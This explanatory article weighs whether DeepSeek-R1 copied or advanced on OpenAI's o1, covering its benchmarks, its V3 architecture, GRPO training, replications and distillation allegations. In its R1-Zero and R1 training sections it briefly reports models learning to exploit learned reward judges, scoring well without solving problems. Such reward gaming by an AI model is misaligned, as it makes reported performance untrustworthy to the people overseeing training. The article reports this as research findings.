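# DeepSeek-R1: Fast Follower or Frontier Innovation?

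## What DeepSeek released and the two readings of it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. It roughly equalled o1, the reasoning model that the US company OpenAI had announced four months earlier, on mathematics and competition programming. Anyone could download R1, whereas OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers.

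The release started an argument about what DeepSeek had achieved. Some observers saw it as fast-following, which means reaching a result soon after someone else has shown that it is possible, with or without access to their methods. Others thought DeepSeek had found something new, either in how it trained R1 or in the efficient design of the model R1 was built on. The argument mattered outside AI research because both camps drew conclusions from it about US limits on chip sales to China.

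### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. One way to make it useful is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate example answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, supervised training requires researchers to write out the correct answer and the steps that lead to it, while RL only requires them to grade the result.

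RL works best where a machine can check the answer, as in a mathematics contest, and the gains there were large. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary chat model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems and o1 solved 79.2%, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1. It fine-tuned six smaller models, which Alibaba and Meta had published in their Qwen and Llama families, on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1's help. OpenAI separately alleged that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models.

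R1 has open weights. The weights are the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, study it and train it further. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but did not release the training data or a way to rebuild the weights from scratch.

### From o1-preview to the fall in Nvidia's shares

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the main method, which was to use large-scale RL to train the model to reason in a chain of thought. Accuracy rose smoothly with both more RL and more computation spent on each answer. OpenAI published curves for both effects, a page of test scores and several sample chains of thought.

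OpenAI left out nearly everything an engineer would need to repeat the work, including the RL algorithm, how it scored attempts, the training problems and the model's size. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took the last of these to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training on o1's reasoning.

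Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first thought that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step separately and ran a search over possible steps while the model answered. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he worked through the simpler possibility that RL training alone had produced o1's behaviour.

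DeepSeek was then a small company that had grown out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, it put a reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat website. Users could see the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek did not release the weights or a paper. OpenAI released the finished o1 in early December. Later that month DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model it would build R1 on. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek said V3 had cost less than $6 million to train, but that figure covers much less than it seems to.

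DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, together with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained from V3's base model by RL alone, with no example reasoning to imitate. The next day, Lambert reported in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train such models, fell by about 17%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, called the fall "baffling" that week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that companies put all their savings in training costs into training better models.

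### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. Its table has figures for both models on ten tests.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems (%) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
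| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| DROP | Reasoning over a passage of text (F1 score) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice general knowledge (%) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks. R1's AIME lead, which headlines repeated, is about a tenth of a question on a fifteen-question exam. Narrow gaps like this also deserve little weight because the two companies ran the tests separately, each with its own prompts and settings. DeepSeek's researchers explained that they could not easily access o1 from mainland China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports.

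The wide gaps are harder to dismiss, and they all favour o1. DeepSeek attributed R1's weaker results on practical software work to a shortage of RL training data for such tasks. V3, the model R1 was built on, had scored only 24.9 on SimpleQA, so R1 seems to have inherited most of its weakness in factual recall.

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 less closely on an outside test, coming near only to o1's lowest effort setting. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles designed so that memorised knowledge helps little. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 15.8% of the puzzles, while o1 solved 20.5%, 31% and 35% at its low, medium and high settings. R1 cost about 6 cents a task, compared with 43 cents for o1's lowest setting and $1.31 for its highest.

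OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but had not yet put it on sale when R1 came out. ARC Prize measured a preview version of o3 at 75.7% on the same puzzles, or 87.5% with far more computation. R1 therefore roughly matched the model OpenAI was selling, while OpenAI was already demonstrating o3 as the successor. These scores all date from around January 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken them.

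### The case for a follower and the case for an innovator

Amodei gave the best-known statement of the follower reading. He said R1 "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1" and was "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective than V3". He argued that companies had only just begun to spend money on RL for reasoning, and that at this early stage, raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. This meant that for a short time, any company with a strong enough base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Consistent with this account, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

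Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and praised its engineering as genuine and impressive, though he thought its cost followed an industry-wide trend. He is a competitor and was writing to defend export controls, so his comparisons with Anthropic's unpublished costs are worth checking. His interests matter less for his point about R1, because Lambert, who had no such stake, largely agreed with it. Lambert called R1 a true replication of o1 and described the first two steps of its training as scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed at length.

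Yet Lambert also called the release "a major transition point" because it gave the field a recipe for reasoning models. Until then, the field had lacked a founding paper on them and had relied on "potentially misleading blog posts".

The ARC Prize team went further, calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". They had earlier guessed that OpenAI needed human experts to label the steps in o1's training examples, which would have made human labour the bottleneck. R1-Zero was trained without such examples and still solved 14% of the ARC puzzles, close to R1's 15.8%. The team concluded that human examples are unnecessary wherever a machine can verify answers reliably, though they thought such examples still helped a model reason across a wider range of subjects. Amodei's essay does not discuss R1-Zero.

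Other defenders of DeepSeek's originality made a more modest case. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas" while building on what others had done, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reported. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said of the efficiency techniques that many "aren't new ideas", but that combining them into a cutting-edge model was a remarkable feat. (The remark appears in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*.)

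DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said before R1's release that he did not want to run a follower. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, summarised by ChinaTalk, he spoke of proving to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams could deliver "hardcore innovation". His comments are good evidence of what DeepSeek was trying to do and help explain why the company published so much, but they do not establish whether R1 met that ambition.

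Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote on X on 28 January that DeepSeek's paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. His concession carries some weight because he had good reason to play down a rival. However, he was judging from the published paper, and his remark covered only some of the core ideas.

### Four questions inside one label

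Much of the disagreement over whether DeepSeek is a "follower" or an "innovator" arises because people use the same word to mean different things. Amodei was mostly talking about who was first, and ARC Prize about what the rest of the world could now learn, so both can be right.

Public dates and scores show that OpenAI was the first to build a reasoning model with large-scale RL, and DeepSeek's researchers agree. They credit the o1 series as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and add that no other published approach had reached o1's general level. The idea is older than either model. In *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum commenter recalls countless discussions of RL on chains of thought in 2022 and 2023, and wonders why nobody had done it at scale sooner. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company had also tried RL on a base model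 with no examples, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, though Lambert mentions rumours that it had.

*Who published it first?* Anyone can check this using published papers and their dates. DeepSeek makes the narrow claim that R1-Zero was the "first open research" to show RL alone producing reasoning in a language model. A reader can test this by looking for earlier papers and by checking whether R1-Zero really started without examples to imitate. A claim to have released the first downloadable reasoning model would be false, because Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. That model solved 50% of the AIME problems.

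DeepSeek's discovery of the method was not entirely independent, in that everyone in the field knew from 12 September 2024 that RL on long chains of thought worked, and knowing that an approach works saves a lot of searching. But there is some evidence that DeepSeek worked out the details itself. In a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, its researchers had described the RL algorithm they later used for R1. The R1 report also describes failed attempts with step-by-step rewards and with tree search, the same kinds of method that outsiders had suspected behind o1. A team that had OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to try them. Dated logs of DeepSeek's experiments would be better evidence, but the company has not published any.

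*Did DeepSeek train on a rival's outputs?* This question is about data, so the answer could be yes even if DeepSeek worked out the whole method itself. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. Relevant evidence would include OpenAI's records of who queried its models, a full account of DeepSeek's training data, and tests for traces of one model's style in another's text. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so anyone who queried the model could collect only answers and summaries, and R1 had no full chains of thought from o1 to imitate. Text from OpenAI's ordinary chat models was much easier to get, and it could have entered V3's training data on purpose or because so much of it was already on the web.

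## What the technical reports show was new

Who published first is the easiest of these questions to settle, because DeepSeek's papers describe both the design of V3 and the training of R1 in unusual detail. Several of V3's main ideas were published before OpenAI announced o1-preview, so they did not come from o1, though they may draw on other people's work.

### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it uses a mechanism called attention in each layer of the network to draw on the text so far. The layer turns every token into a key, a list of numbers for matching, and a value, which carries content. It then compares a query from the current token with all the earlier keys and blends the values according to how well their keys match. Each layer of V3 makes 128 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In the original design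 of attention, each head has its own keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory access is the main bottleneck because the chip has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. This slows reasoning models badly, since they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

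Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in mid-2024, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. A learned matrix reduces the layer's 7,168-number description of a token to 512 numbers, which are cached instead of full keys and values. Two more matrices can expand them into keys and values for every head, but the software can skip much of that work. Expanding a key and comparing it with a query are both matrix multiplications, so engineers can merge the key-expansion matrix with the one that produces queries in advance, then compare queries with the compressed entries directly. The usual way of encoding word order prevents this merger because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on its position, and the rotation falls between the two matrices. DeepSeek avoided the problem by putting position into a separate 64-number key that all the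 heads share.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions that explain the saving. With 128 heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576. At two bytes per number, MLA needs 1,152 bytes instead of 65,536, a 57-fold reduction, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Across V3's 61 layers, a chain of thought 32,768 tokens long needs about 2.3 gigabytes of cache instead of 131. Each H800 chip DeepSeek used has 80 gigabytes of memory.

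The 57-fold figure somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because competing models had already replaced ordinary attention with versions that store less. Multi-query attention (2019) made all heads share one set of keys and values, and grouped-query attention (2023) made each small group of heads share a set. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 among the models that adopted the grouped version. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama-3.1 405B. Some of the gap with Llama arises because Llama-3.1 405B has about twice as many layers as V3. Per layer, Llama stores 4,096 bytes per token, about 3.6 times as much as V3 does with MLA.

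DeepSeek also claimed that MLA does not reduce quality. In its V2 experiments, MLA performed better than ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention performed worse. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, found this surprising because the compressed matrices hold less information than the ones they replace. They suspected that the separate position key explained the gain, but noted that DeepSeek had published no experiment isolating its effect. The research group Epoch AI was also unsure how far to trust the V2 results, and noted that MLA does more arithmetic. In V3, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

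MLA is a real invention, and its adoption by other companies is probably better evidence of its value than DeepSeek's own tests. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, GLM-5, Ling 2.5 and Mistral Large 3 among the models that use it. The Indian company Sarvam kept grouped-query attention for its 30-billion-parameter model and chose MLA for its 105-billion one. This fits what colleagues told Raschka, that MLA works well only in models above roughly 100 billion parameters. MLA also requires custom software to run, and not every company needed it. Meta stayed with grouped-query attention in Llama 4.

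### Mixture of experts

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, and these blocks usually hold most of a model's parameters, or weights. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole block. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In nearly every layer, a router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B.

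Google researchers had built large MoE language models years before DeepSeek did, and Raschka traces the shared expert to the DeepSpeedMoE paper of 2022. DeepSeek's main change, published in January 2024, was to divide the experts into smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, there are 120 possible pairs. If every expert is split into four and each token uses eight of the resulting 64, the amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations rises to about 4.4 billion. Each expert can then specialise more narrowly.

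The V3 report puts more emphasis on load balancing. Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers had usually addressed this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the training objective. But the penalty conflicts with the goal of predicting text, and the model gets worse if it is too strong.

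V3 instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. If two experts score 0.60 and 0.59 for the last of the eight places, and the first is overloaded while the second is underused, the second takes the place after about six steps. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, since the model still weights each expert's output by the original score.

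DeepSeek's name for the method, "auxiliary-loss-free", is nearly right. V3 keeps only a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage. DeepSeek's report credits the bias method to a separate paper from earlier in 2024, so V3 was only its first large-scale use.

MoE designs became much more common in 2025, though other developers did not simply copy V3's. Moonshot kept DeepSeek's design but scaled it up for Kimi K2. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has fewer, larger experts, with two active at a time.

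### Low-precision training and slow chip links

Most developers trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers (FP8), which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can cause its neighbours to be rounded away. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, which limits the rounding error to that block, and regularly moved running totals into higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. Others had already trained models in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites their work and claims to be the first to show that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

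Much of the remaining engineering dealt with communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them, and the H800 has slower links than the H100 that US companies could buy. V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets them do both at once. Wang and Kantarcioglu mention later work showing that one of DualPipe's features, feeding data in from both ends, was unnecessary. Epoch AI estimated that the training run still achieved only about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed, and attributed this to the difficulty of training MoE models.

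V3 also learned to predict one extra token ahead during training, an idea DeepSeek credits to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues.

### GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that simplifies the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's February 2024 paper on a small mathematics model.

Any method of this kind needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, so that a correct answer to a hard question is reinforced more than a correct answer to an easy one. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that is usually about as large as the first and is trained to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This takes a lot of compute and memory, and it is hard to do well for long reasoning because the language model may later retract what it has written so far.

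GRPO has no value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer *i*, meaning how strongly training should push towards it or away from it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for that answer and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Two safeguards limit the size of each update and the model's drift from a reference copy.

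Suppose the model tries a question 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If 4 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

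This last case shows why the base model matters. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. At a 15.6% success rate, the chance is 93%. Epoch AI made the same point in general terms and concluded that having a base model as good, cheap and fast as V3 was most of the difficulty.

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on competition mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse when lambda, which controls how far it relies on the value model's intermediate estimates, was at a common default of 0.95. When the researchers raised lambda to 1.0, PPO came close to GRPO. On DeepSeek's evidence, GRPO mainly saves memory, computation and tuning effort, and does little to raise the best performance a model can reach.

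Kool and colleagues had already proposed using a model's other samples as the baseline in 2019. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats GRPO as closely related to PPO, with a very similar objective. Even so, GRPO caught on quickly, and people soon began to modify it. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a mathematics system that uses GRPO without the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, and with a looser limit on how much an unlikely token's probability can rise.

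### R1-Zero

The February 2024 paper had used GRPO conventionally. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a model on 776,000 worked examples, then ran RL with a learned reward model, a second network that rated the answers. RL raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek removed both supports. It gave V3's base model only a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer. Simple programs computed the reward, which had one part for accuracy and one for format. They checked accuracy by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests, and format by checking that the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers. Neither part assessed the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because, in its experience, a model in long RL training finds ways to score well on them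 without solving the problem.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025. In the January 2025 version, the final score was 71.0%. The most likely reason for the difference is a longer run. Epoch AI estimated from the January version's graphs that training lasted about 8,000 steps, while in the revised version accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

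The answers grew longer during training, although the reward included no term for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that emerged from RL alone, but later replications cast some doubt on that interpretation.

DeepSeek's claim that R1-Zero had no examples to imitate is true only of the RL stage. The revised paper acknowledges that V3's base model had been trained on a significant volume of worked reasoning in mathematical and programming data, and that this let it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from.

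### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, again starting from V3's base model.

1. **Cold start.** The researchers collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand such examples.
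2. **Reasoning RL.** This repeated R1-Zero's method with an added reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.
3. **Broad fine-tuning.** The model from stage two generated about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects, and trained the base model afresh on all 800,000.
4. **Final RL.** The last 1,700 steps mixed checkable problems with general requests, for which learned reward models judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those judges only in the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them when training went on longer.

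DeepSeek published scores for each stage.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces (rating) | Aider-Polyglot (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 1534 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 1687 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| After broad fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1746 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model. The full four-stage process raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's, and R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on graduate-level science, 75.8% to 71.5%. R1 improved mainly in programming and in how pleasant it was to use. The human-edited examples were almost unnecessary for competition mathematics, at least, which supports ARC Prize's view that R1-Zero was the more important result. But R1-Zero would have been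 a poor product, and R1 owed much of its popularity to fairly ordinary fine-tuning.

### Earlier and parallel work on reasoning

RL on mathematics predates 2024. *DeepSeekMath* lists two earlier projects, WizardMath and Math-Shepherd, that applied PPO to mathematical problems. Replacing the learned judge with a program also predates R1. Lambert's group at the Allen Institute for AI did this in Tülu 3, published in November 2024, and named the technique "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Tülu 3 used it as a last step, after training on examples and then on preferences, and the gains were modest compared with R1-Zero's.

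The closest parallel to R1 is Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, which was released the same day and scored 77.5% on AIME. Moonshot also trained its model without a value model, tree search or step-by-step rewards. Two Chinese companies therefore arrived at much the same simple recipe within months of o1-preview, so it was probably not very hard to find by then. However, Moonshot first trained Kimi k1.5 on examples of reasoning, and it did not release the weights.

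R1-Zero remains distinctive because it skipped the examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes this use of pure RL as DeepSeek's major innovation. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that almost all the work on RL for language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1.

These comparisons are all between published papers, so they can show that DeepSeek was first to describe MLA or to report an experiment like R1-Zero, but not that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic lacked an equivalent. Those companies did not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders could judge the models only by performance, speed and price. Epoch AI's best guess in early 2025, based on comparing V3 with the US companies' models, was that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months in software efficiency. If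 so, the US companies had matching or better techniques, though perhaps very different ones.

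## What replications, cost records and copying claims show

Anyone could download R1 and check its scores, but no one could tell from the weights whether DeepSeek had trained the model as its paper described. Other groups tested that by following the paper's method themselves. They had to supply the training code and training problems, because DeepSeek had released neither.

### Open replications of R1-Zero

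V3's base model was too large for most groups to train, so several started instead from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had already tried the R1-Zero method on it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL.

Two open projects had beaten that score by the end of March 2025. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu et al., 2025) used 129,000 problems and PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, with lambda set to 1.0. It reached 48.1% in about a tenth of DeepSeek's steps. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) used 17,000 mathematics problems and reached 50% in about half of DeepSeek's steps, after a first attempt with plain GRPO had stalled at 30%. The largest single improvement, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because those give GRPO no training signal.

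These results confirm DeepSeek's central claim that RL can produce long, self-checking reasoning in a base model without first training it on example solutions. They also make GRPO look less important, because PPO did about as well. The 30% result suggests that DeepSeek's first paper left out important practical details, although outsiders needed only two months to work out their own.

Neither project came near R1-Zero's 77.9%, probably because Qwen2.5-32B is a much weaker starting point than V3. Weak starting models had also limited DeepSeek's early experiments. RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter MoE model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

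### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

If the base model matters this much, RL may only be bringing out abilities the model already had. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) tested base models before any RL and found that V3's base model already produced the self-correcting "aha" passages that DeepSeek had presented as emerging during training. The paper also identified a flaw in GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from the algorithm rather than from better reasoning.

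According to DeepSeek's revised paper, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, so RL greatly strengthened the habit of self-checking even if it did not create it. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000, perhaps partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length around then.

Yue and colleagues (2025) asked the question more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. RL-trained models clearly outperformed their base models at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that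 RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while slightly narrowing the range of problems it can ever solve.

One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On that measure, the DAPO model stayed ahead of its base model even at large k. Their result depends on a language model's judgement of the reasoning.

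This dispute is hard to settle with real base models because nobody outside the developer knows what data they were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic puzzles. They first trained the models on puzzles that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO with puzzles of various lengths and checked every step of the answers.

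On puzzles of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' finding. RL on puzzles of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder puzzles by as much as 42 percentage points. Training on puzzles far beyond the model's ability did not produce this gain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that RL adds ability when the base model has room to improve and the training problems are at the edge of what it can do. Their models had only 100 million parameters, so the result shows that RL can add ability but leaves open how much of R1-Zero's improvement was of this kind.

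In *Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 paper, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and still raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Some Qwen models evidently have ways of solving math problems that almost any RL will bring out, so any successful replication on Qwen is weaker evidence about other base models, such as V3.

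Mathematics and programming are well covered in V3's training data, so much of R1-Zero's gain probably came from making better use of abilities V3 already had. The gain is still large in practice, since most users ask a question only once. But this shifts some of the credit from the RL recipe to V3, where Amodei had put it.

### The copying allegations

That shift makes V3's training data more important. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation.

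On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories' capabilities in order to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times. OpenAI based this on an internal review that outsiders cannot inspect. The review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their access to OpenAI's models and collected outputs automatically.

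Most of the memo's evidence concerns what DeepSeek did after R1's release. If accurate, it shows that DeepSeek was willing to distil rivals' models, but not how the company made R1. Politicians and analysts have tended to conflate the two. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in testimony that April that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", and added that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data. However, the reasoning examples described in *DeepSeek-R1* came from DeepSeek's own models.

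Other claims concern later models too. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, mentions in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that some developers suspected DeepSeek of using Google's Gemini for the mid-2025 update of R1. Anthropic also says DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies that harvested outputs from its Claude models.

During peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper, they say that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. The researchers deny deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the last phase of the base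 model's training.

This denial covers OpenAI's reasoning examples and the base model's data, but not the examples DeepSeek used to turn that base model into the V3 chatbot. DeepSeek reused some of those examples in R1's broad fine-tuning stage. It is still unknown whether any of them came from a rival's chatbot.

As further evidence, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 output could have reached the web. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, which was newer than the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The experiment makes it unlikely that the method needs leaked reasoning from o1, but it cannot rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already widespread on the web by 2024.

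Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

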